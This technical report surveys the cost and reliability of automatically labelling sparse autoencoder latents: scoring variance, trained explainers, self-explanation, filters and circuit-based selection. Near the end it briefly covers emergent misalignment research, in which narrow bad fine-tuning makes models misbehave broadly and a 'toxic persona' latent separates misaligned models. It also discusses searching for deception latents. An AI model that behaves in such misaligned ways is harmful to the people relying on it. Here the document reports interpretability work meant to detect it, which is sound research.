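Here r is the correlation with 20 passages. Pythia would need about 90 passages and Apertus about 260, though the Apertus figure is very uncertain because its correlation is close to zero. Each draw also produced a new explanation, and scoring one explanation on more passages can't average out differences between explanations. For latents that differ as much as those of Paulo and colleagues, 100 passages should be plenty.

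Simulation and purity have a different problem. The table shows the average score over all latents in each of the five draws.

| Draw | Simulation, Pythia | Simulation, Apertus | Purity, Pythia | Purity, Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.206 | 0.151 | 0.554 | 0.559 |
| 1 | 0.273 | 0.205 | 0.623 | 0.610 |
| 2 | 0.522 | 0.459 | 0.485 | 0.460 |
| 3 | 0.081 | 0.085 | 0.394 | 0.398 |
| 4 | −0.124 | −0.128 | 0.302 | 0.283 |

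With 239 latents, the average simulation score should vary by about 0.02 between independent random draws. It varied by as much as 0.65, and the five draws ranked in the same order for both models. Something about each draw must have affected nearly every latent in the same way. The program may have used the same random seed for every latent and so picked the same positions from each list of 100 passages. Scoring more latents would reproduce the shift, whatever its cause.

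One Pythia latent shows that differences between explanations did not cause the variation in simulation scores. In three of the draws, the explainer gave it the same label, "Algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions", but the simulation scores were 0.25, 0.73 and −0.01. The detection score was 0.65 each time.

The simulation test also seems to require information that the label doesn't contain. The paper describes predictions for every token, but under the printed prompt the scorer gives one number per passage. If all the passages come from a latent's 100 strongest, a label that only mentions equations, for example, doesn't help the scorer guess which of several equations activates the latent most. A correlation over ten unrelated pairs of numbers has a standard deviation of about 0.33, close to the spread that the study found within most draws. Using all 100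 passages would remove the differences between draws, but the scores could end up near zero. A better fix is to include passages where the latent doesn't fire and to predict activations token by token, as Bills and colleagues did.

Fuzzing was only slightly better than guessing, with average scores between 0.51 and 0.57, so there was little to measure with a larger sample. van der Ben and colleagues conclude that nobody should rely on fuzzing alone. That conclusion may be too strong for fuzzing in general, since Paulo and colleagues' version agreed well with human ratings. The two results show that pipelines can use the name "fuzzing" for tests of very different difficulty.

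The paper claims more broadly that these choices affect scores more than the type of autoencoder does. Its analysis divides variation in scores among corpus, draw, explainer, wording and architecture. Architecture accounts for at most 3 percent of that variation in seven of eight cases and 15 percent in the other, detection on Apertus. This is a good reason not to compare scores from different papers. Comparing two dictionaries within one project is safer, because using the same corpus, prompts and random seed for both should cancel most of a shift that affects all latents alike.

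The researchers recommend repeating an evaluation with several random draws before trusting it. A score passes if its intraclass correlation is at least 0.5 and the top lists overlap at least twice as much as expected by chance. Five draws with four scores took about 6,000 calls for Pythia. At 1,000 input tokens per call and $1 per million tokens, that would cost about $6, which is worth spending before scoring millions of latents.

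### Kinds of latent that a sample will miss

A sample that measures the average well may contain no example of a rare kind of latent. If one latent in 100,000 responds to a particular sort of deception, a dictionary of 16.25 million has about 160 of them. The chance that 500 random latents include none is:

```
(1 − 1/100,000)^500 = 0.995
```

A random sample needs about 300,000 latents to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one relevant to the behaviour. Explaining that many, without scoring them, would cost about $330 at the prices above, and someone would still have to search the labels for it. A search aimed at the behaviour would need far fewer latents.

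A small sample can also miss a kind of latent that appears many times in the full dictionary. When 500 random latents include none of a given kind, the 95 percent upper limit on its frequency is about 3/500, or 0.6 percent. In the transcoders for Gemma 3 27B, that limit would allow for as many as 97,500 such latents.

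## Small trained explainers, self-explanation and labels read from the weights

Some projects need a label for nearly every latent in a dictionary, because a sample can miss rare kinds. They can avoid the expense of running a large general model on each one. In 2024, Transluce used small fine-tuned models to choose the best of 25 candidate labels for about two cents. Newer explainers work from a latent's direction instead of text that activates it, and a single matrix multiplication can list the tokens each latent promotes at almost no cost. But each of these methods fails on some latents, often at particular depths in the model.

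### Transluce's pipeline

Choi and colleagues labelled all 458,752 MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and different kinds of text can produce each sign. One neuron has its highest values on phrases like "eastern sierra" and "east coast", and its lowest on text about Portland and Puget Sound. The group therefore labelled each sign separately, for a total of 917,504 labels.

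The explainer wrote 25 candidate labels for each sign. Each prompt contained a different selection of 10 to 20 strongly activating passages, so that the candidates would vary. In an example with five candidates for one neuron, four scored 0.28 or less, including "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation", which scored 0.01. The fifth, which listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab", "LAB" and "CAB", scored 0.86.

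These are simulation scores, calculated on 25 passages the explainer hadn't used: the 20 with the strongest activations and five random ones. Simulating 25 candidates per sign with a large prompted model would have been too slow and expensive, so the group instead fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to read a label and a passage and output a number from 0 to 10 for every token, in one pass and without instructions or worked examples.

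Training this simulator well requires accurate labels, which the group didn't have yet. The group therefore trained a first version on randomly chosen candidate labels for about 2,100 neurons. It used that version to rank the candidate labels for another 2,000 neurons, then trained the final simulator on the top-ranked ones.

Transluce also used the winning labels to improve the explainer. GPT-4o mini wrote 50 candidate labels for each activation sign of 2,000 neurons, and Transluce fine-tuned the same model to produce the winner in one attempt. The fine-tuned model then wrote the 25 candidates for every label in the published database. Transluce also trained Llama 3.1 8B on the database labels of 8,000 neurons. It scored slightly higher than the fine-tuned GPT-4o mini, but a shortage of GPUs made it slower to run, so the database doesn't contain its labels. Transluce has released both the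 8B explainer and the simulator.

**What it cost.** An appendix gives the token counts, the GPU-hours and two subtotals:

```
input     50.79 billion tokens × $0.30 / million  = $15,237
output     0.60 billion tokens × $1.20 / million  =    $714
simulator  2,891 A100-hours    × $1.79            =  $5,174
total                                               $21,125
```

The token prices here are inferred. They reproduce the appendix's subtotal of $15,951.40 to the cent and are twice the ordinary price of GPT-4o mini at the time, presumably because fine-tuned models cost more to use.

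The total is $0.046 per neuron. The token counts suggest that this covers both signs, though the appendix doesn't specify. Spread over 25 calls for each sign, they average 2,214 input tokens and 26 output tokens per call. If the total covered only one sign, the average would be 4,429 input tokens, far too many for at most 20 passages of 95 tokens. Each label therefore cost about 2.3 cents, not counting collecting the passages or training the models.

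A sparse autoencoder latent never has a negative activation, so it needs only one label. Labelling the 16.25 million transcoder latents of Gemma 3 27B at 2.3 cents each would cost about $374,000, a quarter of the $1.5 million estimated earlier.

**Comparison with a person.** One of the researchers wrote labels for 100 neurons, averaging three attempts per neuron and using the simulator to help choose between them. Each automatic label was the best of 25 attempts, which gave the automatic labels an advantage. On fresh passages, they scored 0.61 on average and the human labels 0.55. The simulator had learned from automatic labels, which could have favoured them, so the group repeated the test with an ordinary prompted Llama 70B. Both scores fell, but the automatic labels still scored higher, at 0.38 compared with 0.34.

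The average score was lowest around layer 11 of 32. A neuron with a plausible label can also fire on unrelated text. For example, the group found "bible" neurons that fired on passages with no biblical content. The test would largely miss this because only five of its 25 passages are random.

### How many candidates are worth buying

The average score of the best candidate follows a power law in the number of candidates, k:

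```
average best score = ceiling − a × k^(−b)
```

Choi and colleagues fitted this curve to the scores for up to 25 candidates, and it correctly predicted the scores for 26 to 50. The first few extra candidates help most, but the cost rises in proportion to the number of candidates, since each needs its own explainer call and simulation. Fine-tuning the explainer is more efficient than adding candidates, since the ordinary GPT-4o mini would need about 150 candidates to match 50 from the fine-tuned version.

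In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) explained individual weights in small models, some of which had been trained so that nearly all their weights are zero. Gemini 3 Flash wrote between 1 and 150 candidate explanations for each weight, and a program kept the best one. Each candidate was a short Python function that predicted where removing the weight would change the model's output. In the sparse models, the share of weights with a good explanation rose with the number of candidates and levelled off at about 100 candidates. Going from 20 candidates to 100 makes each weight five times as expensive to explain. In the ordinary dense models, the share stayed low however many candidates they tried.

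Some of the improvement from extra candidates is luck, because the winning candidate may suit only the passages used to choose it. The table gives the percentage of weights that passed with 100 candidates.

| Model | Same text | New text | Reliably, over ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on code | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Sparse, trained on stories | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Dense, trained on stories | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
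| Pythia 70M, dense | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

For Pythia, more than half of the apparent successes disappeared on new text. Anyone who publishes a winning label's score should therefore recalculate it on new passages. Choi and colleagues did this for 100 neurons and found that the score fell by only 0.04 on average. They estimated that checking the whole database would take 116 GPU-hours, or about $208 at their rate. They decided against it because of the cost, although it was only 1 percent of what they had already spent.

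### Asking the subject model directly

Self-explanation inserts a latent's decoder direction into the subject model where a word would go, and prompts the model to define that word. This is possible because the direction has as many numbers as the activations for one token. The method needs no activating text, so it can produce a label even for a latent that never fired in the corpus.

Self-explanation works poorly without training. The answer depends on how strongly the program scales the latent's direction before inserting it, and the best scale varies. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2026, first released in November 2025), Li, Guo and colleagues tried five scales for each latent of Llama 3.1 8B and kept the best answer. They compared this method with explainers trained on existing Neuronpedia labels. During training, the explainer receives a latent's direction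 at its embedding layer, where words enter the model, and learns to write that latent's label.

The dictionaries have about 131,000 latents per layer, and the researchers set aside 50 per layer for testing. A language model judged how closely each new label matched the existing one, and a fine-tuned simulator like Transluce's measured how well the label predicted activations. Both scores are out of 100.

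| Source of the label | Match with existing label | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 76.2 | 45.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, trained | 74.1 | 45.2 |
| Qwen3 8B, trained | 70.3 | 40.6 |
| Label copied from the most similar latent | 58.5 | 33.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained, best of five | 40.1 | 36.4 |
| The existing label itself | 100 | 43.3 |

The trained Llama 8B's labels had a slightly higher simulation score than the labels it was imitating. Li and colleagues attribute this to noise in the imitated labels, some of which are wrong.

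The researchers argue that a model has privileged access to its own workings and so explains itself better than another model can. For labelling latents, this advantage is small. Llama 70B labelled Llama 8B's latents about as well as Llama 8B did, once the researchers had trained a linear map from the 8B model's activations to the 70B model's. With a randomly initialised map, Llama 70B's match score was 63.9. The gap was much wider for explanations of Llama 8B's full activations, where Llama 8B scored 49.7 on simulation and Llama 70B scored 33.8. The main reason to use the subject model for labelling is that it needs no such map.

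Trained on 1,024 labelled latents per layer, or 0.8 percent of the dictionary, the explainer reached a match score of about 54 (71 percent of its final score) and a simulation score of about 36 (80 percent of its final score). It clearly beat the untrained method on match score but did not improve on it in simulation score.

At 1,024 latents per layer, the whole model needs about 32,000 labels. Writing them with the 40-example prompt would cost less than $30 at the 2024 price of Llama 70B, so there is little reason to label only 0.8 percent of the latents.

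Once trained, the explainer is cheap to run because its prompt contains no passages. If each call takes 100 tokens, an 8B model needs 1.6 trillion operations per latent. At the A100 speed and price used earlier, a million labels would take about 4.4 hours and cost $8, or perhaps $24 in practice. The labels would not be scored, and checking them by detection would still require activating passages.

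### Two successors from 2026

Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, insert the direction partway through the explainer, at the layer that the dictionary belongs to, and train only the layers after it. They tested this on Gemma 3 models with dictionaries of 262,144 latents. The score is the percentage of new labels that a judge considered to agree with Neuronpedia's. For layer 16 of Gemma 3 27B, it rose with the number of training labels:

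| Training labels | Typical latents | Low-numbered latents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| 1,500 | 36.4 | 74.0 |
| 12,000 | 48.1 | 80.5 |
| 48,000 | 52.3 | 80.5 |

Low-numbered latents do better partly because the researchers chose them by a stricter quality standard. Gemma Scope 2's training also prioritizes these latents when reconstructing the activations. But typical latents that met the same standard still agreed only 56.1 percent of the time.

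With 12,000 training labels, agreement fell in later layers, from 48.1 percent at layer 16 to 24.5 percent at layer 53, where only a few layers remain to turn the direction into words. It was also lower in smaller models, at just 3.9 percent at layer 22 of the 1B model. These figures probably make the method look better than it is, because the researchers tested only latents whose existing labels had passed a quality filter. But a disagreement isn't always a mistake. For example, one latent's strongest activations are all on the word "forever". The trained explainer labelled it "forever", while Neuronpedia's label is "lasting, enduring, eternal states".

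Meng and colleagues trained a separate explainer for each layer they studied. At 12,000 labels per layer, doing that for all 62 layers of Gemma 3 27B would take 744,000 training labels that pass the filter. Li and colleagues use a single explainer for all layers, which is more practical for labelling a complete set.

The training carries over to other dictionaries. The explainer for layer 16 was trained only on the dictionary of 262,144 latents, but its output agreed with 64.4 percent of typical labels for a dictionary of 65,536 latents at the same layer. A group that expects to train several dictionaries could save a lot by reusing an explainer. Explainers can also be transferred between models through a linear map, with mixed results. The 27B explainer did slightly better on the 1B model's latents than an explainer trained from the 1B model, but it did worse on the 4B model's latents than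 the 4B model's own explainer.

An explainer trained to imitate existing labels also learns their mistakes. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adds a second stage of training to correct this. After learning from Neuronpedia labels, the explainer writes several candidate labels for each latent in a new set. Another language model writes texts that fit each candidate, and the subject model processes them. A candidate's score is the latent's highest activation on any of its texts. The explainer then trains on pairs of candidates, learning to prefer the higher-scoring one, and the researchers repeat the whole procedure once.

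The new explainer was tested on three models, at two layers each. The main measure was how often texts written from a label activate the latent. The explainer scored between 27 and 58 percent, compared with 16 to 38 percent for Neuronpedia's default labels. It beat labels by Claude Sonnet 4.5 by three to nine percentage points in every case. For one latent in Gemma 2 9B, Neuronpedia's label mentions web development, and a text written from it did not activate the latent. The new label mentions the Dart programming language, and its text produced an activation of 135.5, compared with a maximum of 80.6 on Neuronpedia's page.

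This measure closely resembles the training score, so some of the lead is expected. Both give a high score to a label that produces activations, even if it misses other things that activate the latent, so a label that names only the strongest trigger could do very well. The labels were at least more distinct. Among 2,000 latents of Llama 3.1 8B, the rate at which dissimilar latents received similar labels fell from 15.9 percent with Neuronpedia's default labels to 3.7 percent.

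In Gemma 2 9B, the explainer did best on latents 30 percent of the way through the model and noticeably worse on those at the halfway point. Near the end, it still described what activates a latent well, but its labels matched the latent's effect on the output less and less. Training also takes more compute than plain imitation, because every candidate needs its own generated texts and runs of the subject model. He et al. warn that this could be a problem for very large models.

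### Tokens that a latent promotes

Some prompts give the explainer the tokens that a latent promotes, but those tokens can also serve as a label by themselves. For one latent on Neuronpedia, the most promoted tokens are "description", "analysis" and "account", and the written label is "phrases that convey detailed descriptions and analyses", so the tokens alone would have made a reasonable label. The suppressed tokens, which include "926", "arro" and "zin", don't help to explain the latent.

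For Gemma 2 9B, multiplying a latent's decoder direction by the output matrix takes 1.84 billion operations. At the speed assumed earlier, an A100 could do this for all 5.5 million latents in less than two minutes, for about five cents. But the result for each latent is a list of tokens, and many of these lists make no sense.

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) measured how many latents make sense when judged by the tokens they promote. A latent passes if its ten most promoted tokens have similar spellings and similar embeddings, and if its effect is concentrated on a few tokens. About 24 percent of latents passed in Gemma 2 2B and 26 percent in Gemma 2 9B. More passed at the beginning and end of each model than in the middle.

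The percentages depend on the thresholds, which the researchers set using the median latent of a layer two thirds of the way through each model. The pattern across layers stayed nearly the same when they varied the thresholds.

In Llama 3.1 8B, almost no latents passed in the first layers, and more than half did in the last. For the early layers, Liu and Deng look at the input instead, comparing each latent's encoder weights with the embedding of each token to see which tokens activate the latent. Many early latents passed this test, but almost none did after the first third of the model. The two tests give similar results in Gemma 2 because it uses the same matrix for reading and writing tokens. Llama uses different matrices, so a project needs both tests.

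The promoted tokens reflect a real effect. The researchers paired each latent that had passed with a comparable one that had failed, and switched them off. In 88 to 100 percent of pairs, depending on the layer, the score of the top token changed more for the latent that had passed. A latent that fails may still have a clear role. Some, for example, influence which earlier words the next layer attends to, which a list of tokens would not show.

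Turning the list of promoted tokens into a phrase takes a call to a language model. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh and colleagues (2025) add these tokens to the explainer's evidence, much as Neuronpedia's *np_max-act-logits* prompt does. A prompt with only the tokens and a short instruction could be much cheaper. With 150 input tokens per latent at $1 per million and 10 output tokens at $5 per million, it would cost $200 per million latents. Detection would be a poor test of such labels, since they describe the latent's effect on the output.

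### Token patterns

Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4 simulation with an improved version of a method called Neuron to Graph, which also produces explanations without a language model. It starts with up to 16 passages that activate the latent. For each passage, a program finds the shortest ending that still activates the latent. The program then replaces the remaining tokens one at a time with a blank, and any token that makes no difference becomes a wildcard. The unit that fires on "don't stop" and "can't stop" would get those two phrases as its label, instead of the word "stop".

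The program can check a pattern against any amount of text by simple matching, so testing whether the label is too broad takes little compute.

Building the patterns requires many short runs of the subject model. If each pattern is ten tokens long, trying every length up to ten and then blanking each token in turn takes 155 tokens per passage, or about 2,500 per latent. For Gemma 2 9B, that comes to about $230 per million latents at the 2024 rate, excluding the cost of collecting the passages.

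Patterns work for latents that respond to fixed phrases. They fail for latents that respond to a topic or idea, which people can express in many ways, or that depend on text several paragraphs earlier. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's Python functions have similar limits. For example, they can't test whether a phrase refers to a person. One weight in their study stops the model from closing a quotation too early. A function that used only the current token scored −0.98, because a quotation mark looks the same whether it opens or closes a string. The score rose to 0.83 when the function also used the previous eight tokens.

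## Choosing which latents to label

The simplest way to reduce the cost is to label fewer latents. A program can remove some of them before any language-model call, although the filters that save the most money may also remove the latents that researchers most want to find. Alternatively, a project can label a latent only when somebody needs it. One well-known project labelled 67 of about 590,000 latents this way.

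### Filters that run before any language-model call

A latent that never fires cannot be labelled, because there is no text to show the explainer. Projects usually also exclude latents that rarely fire, since three firings, for example, are too few for both writing and testing an explanation. *DLM-Scope* (2026), a study of language models that fill in missing words instead of writing from left to right, uses 5 million tokens and skips every latent with fewer than 15 estimated firings. This removes latents that fire less than three times per million tokens, though some of them would reach 15 firings on a larger corpus.

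Some latents respond to a position in the context, such as the tenth token, whatever the text is about. To find them in GPT-2, EleutherAI counted how often each latent fired at each position. A program then calculated the mutual information between firing and position, which is zero for a latent that fires equally often everywhere. Earlier layers had more positional latents, but they made up less than 0.1 percent of every layer. In a dictionary of 131,072 latents, that is at most 131, which would cost about $12 to label and score at nine cents each. Filtering them out saves little money, but it prevents the explainer from producing labels that give unrelated passages a false common theme.

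Latents that respond to a single token, or to a few, are much more common. EleutherAI's test for them has two steps:

1. Take the top 80 percent of the latent's activations and count the different tokens. The latent is a candidate if there are 20 or fewer.
2. For each of those tokens, build two nonsense sentences that contain it and 19 random tokens, and run them through the subject model. If the latent still fires on nearly all of them, context doesn't matter.

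The first step uses only the saved activations. The second step distinguishes a latent that fires on every slash from one that fires only on the slash in "coffee/tea". In a sample of 1,000 latents from GPT-2's odd-numbered layers, EleutherAI found that a substantial portion of those in early layers were independent of context. A similar search for latents that depend on the previous token found only a handful.

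Forty sentences of 20 tokens come to 800 tokens per latent. Processing them with Gemma 2 9B costs about $74 per million latents at the A100 speed and price used earlier. Explaining and scoring a million latents costs about $19,300 at $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens. A latent that passes both steps doesn't need a language model, because a program can use the list of tokens as the label.

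### A filter tested on a protein model

Many of the remaining latents have no clear pattern, but judging them costs as much as judging the others. In *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (August 2026), Piotr Jedryszek and Oliver Crook tested whether a program could predict which latents were worth judging.

Boltz-1 predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its sequence of amino acids, which take the place of tokens. The dictionary for one layer has 2,048 latents. The researchers sampled 150 that fire fairly rarely, and 141 remained after a screen removed those that fire too often or in too few proteins. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then did intruder detection on each remaining latent, with five short stretches of protein per trial. A latent passed if Claude was right in at least half the trials. Guessing would be right in about a fifth of them.

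The run made 5,640 requests, an average of 40 per latent, and cost $28.76. Seventeen latents passed, so each passing latent cost $1.69. Output made up about two thirds of the bill, because the judge reasoned before answering and wrote an average of 459 tokens per request. The researchers had estimated the amount of output from a run on easy latents, for which the judge writes short answers, and their estimate was too low by a factor of 2.2.

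The researchers compared two filters. The first keeps latents that recur across training seeds. Retraining a dictionary from a different random start produces a different set of latents, but some reappear with nearly the same decoder direction. The researchers matched each latent with its closest counterparts in two other dictionaries and kept it if the average cosine similarity was at least 0.5, where 1 means identical directions.

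The second filter is simpler and needs only one dictionary. It keeps a latent if it fires at least 20 times and at least half of those firings are on the same amino acid.

| | No filter | Recurs across seeds | Mostly one amino acid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latents judged | 141 | 17 | 25 |
| Latents that passed | 17 | 9 | 14 |
| Judged per passing latent | 8.3 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Total cost | $28.76 | $2.94 | about $5 |
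| Cost per passing latent | $1.69 | $0.33 | about $0.36 |

The researchers didn't measure the cost of the amino-acid filter, so the table uses the average of 20 cents per latent. The seed filter cut the number of requests 4.4-fold, and it cut the cost per passing latent 5.2-fold because the judge also wrote shorter answers about recurring latents. With so few latents, the reduction in requests could plausibly be anything from 2.2-fold to 8.5-fold.

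Five of the 17 passing latents fire at sites that matter for a protein's function. Three respond to amino acids that bind zinc, one to a lysine at binding sites, and one to the histidine in HRD, a three-amino-acid motif found in enzymes called kinases. The seed filter kept only the lysine latent and dropped the other four.

The dropped latents responded to real protein features. The researchers checked the written descriptions against protein annotations and sequence motifs. When the kinase latent fired on a histidine, that histidine was 114 times as likely as histidines in general to be part of an HRD motif. The amino acids that activated the three zinc latents were nine to 13 times as likely to be at zinc-binding sites as other amino acids of the same kinds.

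Latents that respond to one amino acid wherever it occurs tend to recur across seeds. The filter kept six of the seven passing latents of that kind, but only three of the ten that respond to an amino acid in particular contexts. The context-specific latents are probably more useful to a biologist, and their descriptions were more reliable. The annotations supported the stated context for nine of the ten, compared with two of the six testable descriptions of the other kind.

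The amino-acid filter kept four of the five functional-site latents. It removed the kinase latent, which fired only on histidines but on fewer than 20 of them, so the latent might have passed with a larger corpus.

The simple filter did well because Claude, the judge, also relied mostly on amino acids. A rule that picks the intruder from the highlighted amino acids alone was right in 36.3 percent of the trials, compared with 34.3 percent for Claude, and it passed 16 of the 17 latents that Claude passed. In the 150 trials where the intruder's most common highlighted amino acid matched that of the others, Claude was right 15.3 percent of the time, no better than guessing. A free program could therefore have done nearly all of the judging, which cost $28.76.

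So the filter's 14 out of 17 mainly measures its agreement with a judge that has the same preference. Jedryszek and Crook also thought of the filter after studying these 141 latents. They chose the range of firing frequencies after an earlier comparison had found no benefit from recurrence. Both filters need to be tested on new latents.

The $0.33 excludes training two more dictionaries with different seeds, which would probably cost more than judging all 141 latents. The researchers estimate that judging the full dictionary would cost about $420, or $43 with the filter.

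Extra training is a smaller obstacle for large language-model dictionaries. Lieberum and colleagues trained each dictionary of 131,072 latents for Gemma 2 9B on 8 billion tokens, and their reported speed implies that this took about 24 hours on eight of Google's TPU chips. Based on the number of operations, the same job would take about 125 hours on one A100 and cost $224 at the 2024 rate. Training two extra dictionaries would cost about $450 if the project still had saved activations, compared with $12,000 to label and score the original at nine cents per latent. At that scale, the main objection to the filter is that it drops some latents.

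At first, the judge, Claude Sonnet, could write only 16 tokens per response, so it was cut off before it reached an answer. On 20 control latents, each known to respond to one amino acid, its accuracy was 0.17, about what guessing would give. Raising the limit to 512 tokens increased its accuracy to 0.97. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.86 even with 16 tokens, because it tends to reply with just the number.

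Limiting the judge's answers to 16 tokens would have cut the bill for the 141 latents from $28.76 to about $10, but nearly every latent would have looked meaningless. The researchers built the control set only because the scores in a pilot were suspiciously flat. Twenty controls cost about $4 at the average rate, so any project that shortens answers to save money can afford to run some first.

### Labelling on demand

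Someone studying how a model handles one prompt needs labels only for the latents that fire on it. For a prompt of 100 tokens, with 50 active latents per token in each of Gemma 2 9B's 42 layers, the upper limit is:

```
100 tokens × 50 latents × 42 layers = 210,000 latents
210,000 / 5.5 million               = 3.8 percent
```

The true number is lower because many latents fire on more than one token of the same prompt. But labelling and scoring 210,000 latents at nine cents each would still cost about $19,000, so most projects have to narrow the list further.

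A website can label only the latents that visitors look up, by labelling each one when someone first opens its page and saving the result for later visitors. On EleutherAI's single graphics card, an explanation took about three seconds and each scoring call of five passages took 4.3 seconds. Testing a label on 100 passages, one call after another, would take nearly a minute and a half, so the site would have to show the label first and add the score later. Labelling on request also misses the half-price rate that Jedryszek and Crook got by submitting their requests as a batch. Even at twice the price per latent, labelling on request costs less than labelling every latent until visitors have opened the pages of half of them.

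A project can also start from a dataset. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) trains a classifier on the latents' activations, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero, and inspects only the latents with the highest weights. This finds latents that correlate with the answer, whether or not the subject model uses them. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (Shan and Mueller, 2025) compares correlation with attribution, which estimates each latent's effect on the output, as ways to find bias-related latents in Gemma 2 9B. Removing selected latents reduced bias without making the model worse at recognising demographic groups.

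*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks et al., 2024) selects latents by their effect on a particular behaviour. It uses attribution to find a circuit, the small set of latents that accounts for most of that behaviour. For example, if the behaviour is choosing between "is" and "are", a useful measure is the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". A latent's effect is the change in this measure when the model runs on "The teacher" with that latent set to its value on "The teachers".

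Measuring this exactly would take a separate run for every latent. A linear approximation gives an estimate for all of them from two forward passes and one backward pass:

```
effect ≈ (gradient of m with respect to the latent)
         × (value on "The teachers" − value on "The teacher")
```

The estimate is accurate in most of the model but too low in the earliest layers. Marks and colleagues therefore used a slower version that combines gradients from ten points between the two values, which was practical because their model was small. When there is only one input, the program instead estimates the effect of setting the latent to zero. It keeps the latents whose effect exceeds a threshold, and does all of this without labels.

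Bias in Bios is a dataset of short professional biographies. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using the activations of Pythia-70M, a very small model. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could succeed by learning gender. On a balanced test set, it got the profession right only 61.9 percent of the time, while its answers matched the person's gender 87.4 percent of the time.

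The model has three dictionaries of 32,768 latents for each of its six layers, about 590,000 in total. Attribution narrowed these to 67. The researchers read the activating text for each and judged 55 irrelevant to profession, such as those that promote female-associated words. Setting those 55 to zero raised the classifier's accuracy on profession to 88.5 percent and lowered its match with gender to 54.0 percent, close to the 50 percent expected by chance. After retraining, its accuracy on profession reached 93.1 percent, as good as that of a classifier trained on balanced data.

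At nine cents each, labelling and scoring the 67 latents would cost about $6, compared with $53,000 for all 590,000. EleutherAI later ran its pipeline on the whole circuit, which includes the latent described earlier that fires on function words but promotes "her" and "she". A filter that requires a clear pattern in the activating text would have removed that latent, but attribution found it through its effect.

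The task turned out to be easy, though. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, points out that ten of the 55 latents belong to a dictionary placed right after the embedding layer. At that point the model hasn't yet combined any token with its context, so these latents can respond only to single tokens. Removing those ten alone raised accuracy to 85.6 percent, slightly more than removing the other 45 did. Deleting gendered pronouns and titles from the biographies and training a new classifier gave 93.7 percent accuracy without a dictionary.

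The case shows that a short list of latents can be enough, but it doesn't show that labels were necessary. Single-token latents accounted for most of the result here, so a pre-filter should label them with a program instead of discarding them.

Training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it behave badly in unrelated conversations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a study of GPT-4o, narrows the dictionary to the ten latents that most strongly control this behaviour. The researchers then interpreted these ten using manual inspection and automatic explanations. The change in activation of one latent, which they named "toxic persona", perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones they examined.

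*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) follows the same order for open models with dictionaries of about 131,000 latents. After choosing candidates, the researchers tested each one at several strengths, increasing it in normal models and decreasing it in misaligned ones. They looked for the strength that produced the most misalignment with no more than 10 percent incoherent answers. The model has to generate full answers at every strength, so this test is practical only for a short list.

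### Labelling everything or searching first

Searching by activation requires an example of what you want to find. Someone who wants to know whether a model has latents for deception must first collect deceptive text, and will find only latents that respond to that text. With a label for every latent, they can search for "deception" and related words without running the model. They may also find latents that nobody would have thought to look for. A random sample would probably miss such latents if they are rare.

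But a text search depends on correct labels. A search for "Dart" would miss the latent for that programming language, because its Neuronpedia label mentions only web development. A search for "plural nouns" returns too many results, because 101 latents share that label. Latents without enough activating text have no label to search. An empty result is therefore weak evidence that the model has no such latent. A search by activation can find a latent even if its label is wrong or missing.

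Labelling and scoring all 5.5 million latents of Gemma 2 9B would cost as much as doing the same for 82,000 circuits the size of the Bias in Bios one, even if no two circuits shared a latent.

Researchers can also look for unexpected behaviour without labelling the dictionary. In another experiment, Marks and colleagues grouped passages by the activations or gradients they produced in Pythia-70M, then computed a circuit for each group. They published the resulting thousands of circuits unlabelled. In one group, the model predicts the word "to", and the circuit showed two separate mechanisms for this. One latent promotes "to" after words that can take an infinitive, as in "asked to", and another promotes it after an object, as in "would like Britain to". Someone still has to read the circuits to learn this, and a behaviour that is very rare in the text is unlikely to form its own group.

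Most of the cost of full coverage comes from scoring, so a project could label every latent with a cheap trained explainer and use the unscored labels only as a search index. When a search returns 1,000 latents, scoring their labels by detection costs about $18 at the prices above, and the project can afford a better explainer for the latents that matter.

EleutherAI suggested a similar order in 2024, starting with self-explanations, then using its pipeline to find the ones that look wrong and applying the expensive methods to those. The index will still miss latents that the cheap explainer describes badly, including many in the later layers, where trained explainers did worst in some tests. For a topic that matters, a project should also run relevant text through the subject model and label the latents that fire.

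## Storing and serving the labels

The labels, passages and search data for the 16.25 million transcoder latents of Gemma 3 27B would take up about 280 GB, which fits on a laptop. Storing them costs far less than running one graphics card around the clock, which is the minimum a public catalogue needs to let visitors test latents on their own text. Replacing the labels when a better explainer appears can cost more than either the storage or the card, especially if the project also scores the new labels.

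### What a catalogue keeps for each latent

A latent's page on Neuronpedia shows its explanations, a histogram of its activations, the tokens it promotes and suppresses, and similar latents from the same dictionary. The passages that activate it most strongly appear below these, with an activation value for every token. According to Neuronpedia's *SAE Features*, an older guide to these pages, visitors can also vote on explanations or add their own, and some explanations have a score out of 100.

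The table estimates the storage for one latent with 20 passages of 128 tokens, at six bytes per token as before. The search vector lets visitors find a label by meaning. It has 256 numbers in Neuronpedia's setup guide, which is available through the software directory Ecosyste.ms. The other sizes are assumptions.

| Item | Assumed contents | Bytes per latent | 16.25 million latents |
|---|---|---|---|
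| Activating passages | 20 × 128 tokens × 6 bytes | 15,360 | 250 GB |
| Search vector | 256 numbers × 4 bytes | 1,024 | 17 GB |
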